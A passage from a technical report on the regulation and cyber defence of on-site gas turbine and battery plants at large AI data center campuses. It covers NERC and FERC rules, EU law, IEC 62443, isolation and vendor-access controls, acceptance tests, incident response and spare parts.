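That is about to change, because in July FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. The proposal will not bind anyone until FERC approves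 it.

The version that passed the ballot covers computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Older summaries may give a different voltage threshold because a draft that ERCOT (2026) presented in April used 60 kilovolts.

The new standards are about keeping the grid stable. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes drafts from August that would require data centers to share operating data, follow grid operators' instructions and coordinate protection settings. None of the duties it lists concerns cybersecurity, which NERC's large-load group has referred to its Security Working Group. Data centers would also have to record when their breakers open and close, including those for on-site generation. These records would help after an attack because investigators could use them to distinguish a false command from an equipment fault.

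FERC also ordered regional grid operators in June to reform how they connect large loads. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) says the orders do not impose a single national tariff, and Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that the operators' proposals differ. Connection terms will therefore probably continue to vary by region. IFP's *Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* proposes that FERC link faster connections to better security.

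### Applying the tests to three plants

Suppose three campuses each need 1,000 megawatts and have a 1,200-megawatt gas plant. One is permanently off-grid, one can import power from the grid but not export it, and one exports its spare 200 megawatts. Both grid connections are above 100 kilovolts.

| Test | Permanently off-grid | Importing only | Exporting 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the grid | No | Yes | Yes |
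| Net capacity provided to the grid | None | None | About 200 MVA, above the 75 MVA limit |
| Plant in the bulk electric system | No | No, if it has qualifying standby power | Yes |
| Likely CIP category for the plant | None | None | Low |
| April 2026 vendor access rule | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Proposed computing-load standards | Would not apply | Would apply | Would apply |

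The off-grid plant has no CIP duties, but its gas supplier may have separate cybersecurity duties because the Transportation Security Administration regulates critical pipelines. The assessor should check that the site has no grid connection at all. A small utility supply for offices would probably fall below the CIP thresholds, but the owner should still disclose it.

The rules match the risk least well at the importing campus. Its plant may supply most of the electricity for computing and have dozens of vendor links, yet the April rule does not cover them. CIP requires the utility to protect its own bulk electric system equipment, but not the customer's turbines.

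The exporting plant could stop counting as part of the bulk electric system if it cut its exports to 75 megavolt-amperes and arranged qualifying standby power. This change would not affect how hard the controllers are to attack or how much the campus would lose if they failed. The operator should therefore keep the vendor controls even if the law no longer requires them.

### When an off-grid campus connects

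An owner should repeat these tests before closing the new grid breaker for the first time. The results depend on the connection's voltage, the export limit and the standby power agreement, so the utility contract matters as much as the wiring diagram. In Texas, the connection may also subject the campus to curtailment orders. If the owner later asks to export more power, the plant could be classified as part of the bulk electric system even without new equipment.

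The owner and its partners also have to agree on who is responsible. NERC registers generator owners and generator operators separately, so a company that leases turbines to the campus could have its own duties. NERC (2026) proposes the same division for computing sites, between a Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator. At a campus like Abilene, where Crusoe operates the site and Oracle leases it, the companies should settle who takes each role before the rules take effect.

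If some temporary turbines will stay for a few months after the connection opens, the owner should count them in the plant's total and include them in any vendor access controls. Waiting to do this until the permanent plant is finished could leave a gap in both compliance and security.

### Limits on foreign-made batteries and controls

US restrictions on foreign batteries depend mostly on who buys them and who funds the purchase. Starting in October 2027, the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2024 bars the Department of Defense from buying batteries made by six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD. The law does not prohibit private AI companies from buying them.

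Tax law affects more campuses. Under the July 2025 budget law, a battery project that begins construction in 2026 can lose its federal tax credit unless at least 55% of its relevant equipment, by cost, comes from outside a defined group of foreign entities, which includes many Chinese companies. The percentage rises to 75% by 2030. Some service contracts, such as one that gives a company in that group the exclusive right to maintain or operate the equipment, can also disqualify a project. These limits apply only to developers that claim the credit.

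Texas regulates access more directly. Its Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021 bars businesses from making agreements that give companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia direct or remote access to critical infrastructure, including the electric grid. But it exempts access that the business specifically allows for warranty and product support, which is the usual purpose of a vendor monitoring link. A lawyer should also confirm whether the law covers a plant that serves only its own campus.

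The Commerce Department can block transactions that involve technology from foreign adversaries, and has used this power against Kaspersky's antivirus software and Chinese technology in connected cars. The restricted products can change, so the assessor should check the rules on the purchase date and again before a major replacement.

### Lithuania's limit on remote access

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that bars suppliers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law took effect for new installations on May 1, 2025, and gave existing ones until May 1, 2026, to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if they prevent the manufacturer from controlling them remotely.

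This targets the permission that matters most for sabotage, and it costs less than replacing the equipment. But it does not apply to gas turbines, and it would not stop an intruder who stole a trusted local contractor's password. The equipment could also arrive with a malicious program already in it.

### The EU's NIS2 Directive and Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has separate laws for organisations and products. The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including electricity production and data center services. Member states had to turn it into national law by October 17, 2024, but many missed the deadline, so an assessor needs to check the law of the country where the campus is.

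NIS2 treats on-site generation differently from NERC CIP. NIS2's data center category excludes facilities that a company runs only for its own purposes, but the company that runs the power plant might still count as an electricity producer, even if it exports nothing. National authorities may differ on how they interpret this, particularly where one company owns the computers and another sells it power.

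A covered organisation must manage its cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and its senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. It must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, which can include turbine controllers and inverters. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products they sold earlier. The main requirements, such as secure design and security updates, apply from December 11, 2027, but they don't cover products already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them. A turbine controller bought in early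 2027 could therefore lack protections that the law requires in the same model sold a year later.

Neither law directly protects a campus in Texas or Tennessee. American buyers may still benefit if a manufacturer uses the same software everywhere, but they should confirm that their version meets the European requirements.

In January 2026, the European Commission also proposed changes to EU cybersecurity law that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. The proposals do not yet bind suppliers, so a campus cannot rely on its suppliers to comply with them.

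### IEC 62443 and the limits of compliance

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One part covers how an owner manages security, and others cover service providers, complete systems, and the design of individual products. The assessor should therefore check which part a certificate refers to. For example, a certificate for a turbine controller does not cover the network a contractor has connected it to.

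The series has four security levels. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks that use simple methods and few resources. Level 3 assumes an attacker with specialist knowledge of industrial systems and moderate resources, and level 4 assumes one with extensive resources and strong motivation. Level 4 is the closest match to a state attacker, but it is a design goal, and meeting it doesn't show that a system has withstood an attack by one.

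IEC 62443 also distinguishes the security level an owner wants, the level a product can support and the level the installed system achieves. A controller that can support level 4 may still be running with its factory password. An assessment based only on product documents would have overrated the security of the Polish sites that left signature checking switched off.

CIP auditors can establish that an owner has the required controls and records, but low-impact requirements are only a baseline. During FERC's review of CIP-003-11, two members of the public objected that the standard requires owners to detect malicious traffic but sets too few requirements for how they respond. One cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group that has hidden inside American infrastructure networks. FERC answered that owners must already have incident response plans and declined to add specific response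 requirements.

FERC's answer is reasonable for a minimum standard that applies to about 1,700 companies, many of them small. But it does not show that a particular AI campus could remove a skilled intruder before its turbines stopped. An audit also covers a limited period, but a state can study a plant for months and wait for a vulnerable moment.

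## Choosing defences, testing them and planning recovery

An operator should rank defences by what they still guarantee after an intruder has reached the plant's control network. For example, a mechanical overspeed trip still stops a turbine that spins too fast, while a firewall does little against someone already past it. The table lists the defences with the strongest guarantees first.

| Defence | What still holds if an intruder is in the control network |
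|---|---|
| Mechanical or hard-wired trip | The turbine stops before it destroys itself |
| Independent synchronism check | The breaker stays open while its two sides do not match |
| Safe default states | Machines keep regulating themselves when instructions stop |
| Manual operation | Staff can run machines from their local panels |
| Separate control of generators and batteries | An intruder in one system leaves the other supply working |
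| Network separation | The intruder can reach only part of the campus |
| Signed software | Controllers reject altered programs but still obey ordinary commands |
| Unique credentials | One stolen password opens one machine |
| One-way data export | No command can enter by that route |
| Isolation between mobile devices | The intruder cannot use the mobile network to reach other sites |
| Vendor sessions opened on request | Very little, because the intruder is already inside |

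Most operators should do the work in a different order, starting with factory passwords. Staff can change these in days, while a second trip system may need an outage to install. But operators should not count on password changes to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering, developed by the US Department of Energy and Idaho National Laboratory, means designing out severe consequences before adding security software. Stewart and colleagues apply it to batteries in five steps: describing the system, listing the services it must provide, deciding which consequences are unacceptable, tracing how a false command or reading could lead to each of them, and choosing defences along those paths. Engineers trace the physical chain of events, while security specialists look for ways someone could start it.

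In one example from Stewart and colleagues, a battery that charges or discharges too quickly could overheat, especially if its cooling is also misused. One remedy is a circuit that detects an excessive rate of change and makes the inverter respond. They give this a high score, with moderate cost and difficulty. Another remedy is to let the cooling system control temperature without taking commands from the battery's site controller. They rate this as cheap and easy but only moderately valuable, and give the same rating to removing a vendor's cellular modem so that all the vendor's traffic has to pass through the firewall.

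These ratings are expert judgements about grid batteries, and no experiment backs them, so a campus should redo the scoring for its own computing load. The advice to give every critical function at least two independent defences, one engineered and one digital, applies to any plant.

The method saves the most money when a team uses it early. Fox-Penner and colleagues estimate that adding security to a finished battery often costs two to three times as much as building it in. If the owner stops trusting a supplier, replacing a major component such as the inverters can cost $1–10 million.

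### Engineering limits

A hard-wired trip connects a sensor to the fuel valve or breaker through its own wires, so no network message can cancel it. It needs extra sensors and wiring, and the operator has to take the turbine out of service to test the trip. It can fail if it shares a power supply with the controller, or if a technician leaves a bypass in place after maintenance. The trip protects the turbine by shutting it down, so if an intruder pushed forty turbines toward overspeed and every trip worked, the campus would still lose power. But staff could restart the turbines instead of waiting years for new ones.

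Independent synchronism checks prevent the kind of damage seen in the Aurora test, and they cost little. They can fail if they are set incorrectly or if someone leaves the black-start exception switched on after a restart. A key switch for that exception, with an alarm while it is active, would make it easier to notice that it had been left on.

A safe default state is what a machine does when its instructions stop or make no sense. Fox-Penner and colleagues advise that a battery should remain safe when it loses communications. Shutting down would be an unsafe default for the turbines on an AI campus, because forty turbines that all shut down on losing contact would cause a blackout. Each turbine should keep regulating its speed from its own sensors, and the battery should keep steadying the voltage within its local limits. The computers should hold their load or reduce it gradually. The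 main cost is the engineering study, since a default that is safe for one machine can harm another. For example, the frequency would rise if the turbines held a fixed output while the computers shut down.

Manual operation requires trained people on every shift and control panels that bypass the compromised controller. It also takes time. If a crew needed 15 minutes to check and start each turbine, one crew would take ten hours to start forty turbines, and four crews would take two and a half. People cannot smooth load swings by hand, so a campus in manual operation should run only steady computing work.

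Controlling the generators and batteries separately prevents one intrusion from disabling both. In the earlier example, the batteries can then keep 600 megawatts of computing running for up to two hours after the turbines stop. Separation requires a second engineering workstation and separate accounts, and it makes the two systems harder to coordinate. The protection fails if a contractor connects the same laptop to both.

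### Separating networks and planning isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners, distinguishes separation from isolation. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a network and keep operating. The guidance also advises that nobody should be able to control generators or uninterruptible power supplies from a less critical network, which on an AI campus includes the office and computing networks.

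Separation is expensive because the plant needs its own switches, servers, backups and staff to maintain them. Many companies instead use virtual networks, which use software settings to divide traffic on shared equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts virtual networks only as an interim measure, because an intruder who controls the shared equipment could remove the division.

Separating the control and office networks can also fail because of hidden dependencies. The control network may rely on the office network to check passwords or set its clocks, and then stop working when staff disconnect the two. The plant should have its own version of each service it needs, including backups.

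An isolation plan sets out which links staff will cut, in what order and on what trigger. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a five-step example for a fictitious transmission company. A campus could adapt it as follows:

1. Close all remote vendor sessions.
2. Block access to the plant from on-site offices.
3. Cut data links between the plant and the computing network.
4. Cut the less important links to the utility and gas supplier.
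5. Cut every remaining link and run the plant's controls alone.

Staff can isolate the control network without islanding the campus. Electricity can still flow through the grid breaker after they cut the data links, and they should normally keep that supply. The operator should agree the last two steps with the utility and the gas company in advance, because both companies may depend on the readings. The computing network also needs a fixed load limit to follow after step three.

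Isolation has its own risks. Controllers miss security updates, outside experts can no longer spot faults remotely, and staff carry more files in on removable drives, which can bring in malware. The operator should keep a paper copy of the recovery plan, since an intruder could delete the electronic one.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA asks operators to plan for a worst case in which they cannot trust telecommunications, internet services or vendors, and intruders are already in the control network. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the initiative is not binding. This scenario is still useful for a campus whose turbines depend on several outside companies.

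### Letting data out and vendors in

One-way data export lets a manufacturer monitor its turbines without being able to send them commands. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, recommends copying the plant's database of readings through a one-way link to a buffer network, where vendors read the copy. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware, so a wrong setting cannot open a path back to the plant.

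The diode only ensures that data flows one way. It does not check whether the data is true or stop an intruder who gets in through a forgotten modem. It can also disrupt software that waits for a reply before sending more data. If the export stops, the vendor may assume that nothing is wrong. The plant should send a regular signal that the link is working, and both companies should receive an alarm when it stops.

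The larger drawback is slower repair, because a vendor cannot fix anything through a one-way link. For repairs, NCSC recommends a brokered session, in which the vendor connects to an intermediary computer in the buffer network. That computer relays the vendor's work to the machine and records it. Staff open the connection when they need it and close it afterwards. The vendor's engineers should also have to confirm their identity with something stronger than a password.

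The cost of a delay depends on how many spare machines are running. If one of forty turbines stops and the other 39 can carry the load, a two-hour wait for someone to approve a session doesn't reduce computing. If the campus is already 150 megawatts short, the same wait would cost about $340,000–410,000, based on Thomas's revenue estimate.

The cost of missed warnings is harder to estimate. A vendor that receives only hourly averages might not notice early bearing wear that more frequent vibration readings would show. Before closing the vendor's permanent connection, the operator should ask which measurements the vendor uses for each warning and include them in the export.

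NCSC prefers one shared route for all vendors, because a single gateway is easier to update and monitor than a separate connection for each company. But an intruder who took over that gateway might reach every machine. Each session should reach only the machines that need work, and a device separate from the gateway should enforce that limit. Brokered sessions can also fail if a busy supervisor gets into the habit of approving every request without checking who sent it.

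### Signed software, passwords and mobile networks

Signature checks do not stop a bad update that the manufacturer has signed, but installing updates in stages limits the harm. In the 1,000-megawatt example, 34 of the forty 30-megawatt turbines can carry the load, so staff should never update more than six at once. Updating all forty would take seven batches, spread over six weeks if staff observe each batch for a week before starting the next. This delays security fixes, and it would not catch malicious code set to activate later. Older controllers may not support signature checks, in which case staff have to compare the controllers' programs with a trusted copy.

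Unique credentials cost little, but someone has to manage them. A technician facing a failed turbine at night needs the right password quickly, so the plant should have its own password store and a sealed paper copy. Fox-Penner and colleagues also advise against shared accounts, which make it impossible to tell who changed a setting. Unique passwords don't protect the plant if a vendor keeps all of them in one file, or if an intruder takes over a workstation that is already logged in.

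Isolating devices from each other on a private mobile network would have blocked the route intruders took into the smaller Polish power plant. CERT Polska recommends turning on this isolation and including these networks in penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. Isolation needs little new equipment, but it also blocks legitimate traffic between devices, and the utility or vendor that runs the network has to turn it on. It may not protect the campus if an intruder takes over the utility's central server, which still has to communicate with every device. The campus should therefore put its own firewall between the modem and the plant and allow only the messages the link needs.

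### Acceptance tests

An operator should not accept a new plant, or return a changed one to full service, until it has passed these tests. The protection engineer should set the electrical limits beforehand and be able to stop a test at any time.

| Test | What staff do | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No outside links | Disconnect every data link at once and run at normal load for 72 hours | No machine stops or changes mode; alarms, clocks and logins work; every outside company confirms that its data has stopped |
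| No plant controller | Switch it off at partial load, then at full load, and later return it to service | Voltage and frequency stay within limits; staff can adjust each unit locally; output does not jump when the controller returns |
| No load smoothing | Simulate the loss, then switch smoothing off at low computing load and raise the load in steps | Power and computing staff both receive an alarm; computing falls to its approved limit automatically; shaft vibration stays within the maker's limit |
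| Separation and reconnection | Leave the grid, run alone and reconnect, with the utility and protection engineer present | The planned load keeps running; relays change to the right settings; the synchronism check blocks a simulated mismatch; recordings show a smooth closure |
| Restoration | Load trusted software onto a spare controller and start one machine with it | The program matches the approved copy; staff finish within the target time without outside help |

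A 72-hour test is a suggested starting point because it covers several shift changes and gives training jobs time to start and stop. A campus that expects a longer crisis should test for longer.

Asking the outside companies to confirm that they have stopped receiving data is an easy way to find unlisted connections. If the turbine maker still receives temperature readings after staff have disconnected everything on the diagram, the diagram is missing a connection.

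The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing only one may not reveal its dependence on the others. At a campus, the turbines and the battery might each pass when isolated alone but fail when isolated together, if each relies on the other's network for its clock.

Staff should use simulated signals, with the breaker locked out of service, to test that the synchronism check blocks closing when the supplies are mismatched. They should never try to close a live breaker onto mismatched supplies. An off-grid campus can replace the reconnection test with a test of connecting one turbine to the others.

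Much of this testing can happen at the factory. Fox-Penner and colleagues warn that testing security on a running battery can cause long outages, or give inconclusive results because the owner is afraid to test realistically. But a factory test cannot reproduce the finished campus, so staff should repeat the tests on site, and again whenever the campus replaces a group of turbines or changes its grid connection.

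### One finding from remedy to test

Take the 1,000-megawatt campus with forty 30-megawatt turbines, a full 600-megawatt battery and a 250-megawatt import limit.

During a walk-through, the assessor finds that the turbine lessor has permanent remote access to one engineering workstation that can change settings on all forty turbines and the battery. Someone who took over the lessor's account could stop both supplies, and the campus would have to shed 750 megawatts of load at once.

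**Remedy.** The operator gives the battery its own workstation and accounts on a separate network. It replaces the lessor's permanent connection with a one-way feed. The lessor makes repairs in sessions that staff open on request, and a separate firewall limits each session to six turbines at most. The operator leaves the hard-wired trips unchanged.

To test the defences, staff disconnect the lessor's links and ask it to confirm that its data has stopped. They then open a session and check that the lessor cannot reach a seventh turbine or the battery, and that each attempt raises an alarm. Finally, they carry out a controlled stop of six turbines. The other 34 can produce 1,020 megawatts, so the test passes if all the computing keeps running.

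The remedy leaves some risk, because an intruder who got into the turbine network by another route might still stop all forty turbines. The battery and the grid would then supply 850 megawatts, so the campus would shed 150 megawatts of load instead of 750. The battery would last two hours at full output, so staff could aim to restart the first turbines within that time. The lessor's repairs will also take longer to begin, and the operator should record that delay alongside the benefit.

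### Contract terms for lessors and service firms

The operator should negotiate access before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. Stewart and colleagues expect many vendors to demand interactive remote access as a condition of their warranties. A contract for leased turbines, batteries or maintenance should include these terms:

- The vendor may read agreed data continuously, but it may change settings or software only in a session that the operator has opened. Refusing or closing a session does not void the warranty.
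- Every engineer has a personal account, and the vendor reports departures within one working day.
- The vendor lists all hardware and software components, including every radio and modem, and reports changes before delivery.
- The vendor meets fixed deadlines for reporting breaches, supplying security fixes and answering urgent requests.
- The vendor provides a recent independent security assessment or lets the operator test the equipment.
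- The operator holds current copies of all control programs, settings, manuals and licence keys, and may use them without the vendor's help.
- Local technicians arrive within an agreed time even if phone and internet services are down.
- When a leased machine arrives or leaves, the lessor removes the previous customer's accounts, data and connections.
- The vendor supports the controls for the whole period of use or pays for agreed replacements.

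The support term matters most for batteries. Fox-Penner and colleagues note that a battery may last 20 years, but the makers of some of its computers stop supporting them after a few. The operator should also ask for the component list early, because reconstructing a software list later can cost $1,000–20,000 per asset.

A vendor's record is a useful check on its promises. In late 2017, researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found a flaw in a protection relay and reported it through the US government's industrial security team. The manufacturer did not respond, so the team published a warning in January 2018. According to Fox-Penner and colleagues, the manufacturer released an update only after customers pressured it.

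Holbrook and colleagues report that on-site power contracts typically have stronger penalties for outages than utility contracts do. These penalties give the power company a reason to maintain its plant well, but after a suspected intrusion they also give it a reason to restart the plant before anyone has copied the evidence. The contract should therefore suspend the penalties while the operator investigates.

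### Telling tampering from malfunction

Staff should compare records that an intruder would have to falsify separately. They can check the temperature shown in the control room against a gauge on the machine, and the time of a settings change against work orders and vendor session logs. They should investigate any change that nobody ordered, even if the turbine is still running.

The number of affected machines is another clue. Worn bearings will not stop forty turbines in the same minute, but a loss of gas pressure or a faulty update could. Staff should check the gas supply and recent updates first. If neither explains the stoppage, they should treat it as a possible intrusion. If only one turbine stops, an ordinary fault is more likely, although an intruder could test their access on one machine before attacking the rest.

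*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, describes intruders who use AI to write attack scripts and disguise them as legitimate monitoring software. The intruders target programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) in energy and other sectors. The agencies judge that the intruders are probably exploring systems and preparing for later disruption. They advise owners to look for unusual connections and for changes that have no matching work order.

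Passive monitoring can reveal that kind of preparation. A listening device copies traffic on the control network without sending anything to the machines. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* explains that this works well because controllers tend to exchange the same few messages with the same devices. Useful triggers for an alarm include two machines communicating for the first time and a new program arriving outside planned maintenance. Netresec sells training in this kind of analysis, but the Polish case supports its argument, since the intruders were active for more than ten days before they stopped the plant.

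Monitoring works less well during construction, when new machines appear every week and almost any connection can look unusual. Work orders are then a better guide to which connections are legitimate than a computer model of normal traffic. Monitoring also fails if nobody reads the alarms, or if an intruder uses a vendor's account during a real maintenance session. Fox-Penner and colleagues estimate that modifying an existing site's network for monitoring costs $10,000–100,000, but note that monitoring can cost almost nothing if designers include it from the start.

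The shift supervisor should have authority to close every outside link on suspicion alone. If isolation has passed its acceptance test, the site will lose some vendor data and a few hours of work in a false alarm, but waiting for proof could do much more harm.

### Preserving evidence and restoring control

Staff should make the machines safe, close the outside links and save the evidence before restoring anything. The Polish operators began repairs first, so investigators lost the controllers' own logs.

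With preparation, the plant can avoid much of the conflict between recovering quickly and preserving evidence. Controllers should continuously send their logs to a recorder that nobody can alter from the control network. Netresec recommends storing captured network traffic in the same way. Staff can also replace a suspect controller with a spare and keep the original for investigators. Before disconnecting it, they should photograph its display and ask a specialist whether cutting the power would erase useful evidence from its memory.

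A backup is trustworthy only if staff know when they made it and what it contains. An intruder who spent months in the network may have altered recent copies, so the operator should keep several dated versions offline, including the one that passed the acceptance tests. The operator should also compare every part of the restored program with the approved one, including reusable code modules, which engineers may use in many controllers. In July 2026, US agencies updated the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) with advice on detecting malicious changes in these modules.

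Restoration should begin with a clean engineering workstation, because a compromised one could reinfect any device it connects to. Staff should then check the trips and protection relays, restore the unit controllers for a small group of turbines, and run those turbines under local control. Once enough units are stable, staff can restore the plant controller, followed by vendor connections. They should change every password before reopening any outside link.

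The campus can resume some computing before this is finished. Stewart and colleagues recommend planning reduced operating modes for times when staff cannot trust the data or automation. A campus could run steady computing workloads on a few manually controlled turbines while engineers check the rest. The campus needs a written load limit for that mode, because managers will be under pressure to add load as each turbine restarts.

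### Holding spares when new turbines are years away

Replacing a destroyed turbine has become harder since the end of 2025, when buyers could expect to wait up to three years for a new aeroderivative machine. By September 2026, turbine makers had largely sold out and their first open delivery slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Buyers can get a machine sooner by taking over someone else's order, but in one such deal the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included.

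That premium can be worth paying if the campus would otherwise be short of power. Thomas estimates that a lasting 30-megawatt shortfall costs $300–360 million a year in sales. If the campus still has enough working turbines, the replacement is less urgent because it restores spare capacity for the next failure.

Spare controllers, relays, network switches and sensors are much easier to store than a complete turbine, which few operators will want to keep. The Polish intruders also ruined control electronics without damaging a turbine. Staff should keep enough spare controllers to restart the smallest group of machines that can support cooling, control power and essential computing. Larger campuses should also consider a spare transformer and spare switchgear, since Holbrook and colleagues report very high demand for this equipment.

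An exchange agreement with the manufacturer costs less than owning every part, but many customers may rely on the same stock. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will compete for vendors and supplies in a crisis. An attack on one turbine model could cause all its owners to need the same parts at once, so the contract should reserve specific parts for the campus.

Spare controllers also need maintenance. Staff should keep them disconnected, update them from trusted copies after each approved change, and start one on a test bench at least once a year. Staff should store the spares away from the control building, where a fire could destroy them along with the installed controllers.
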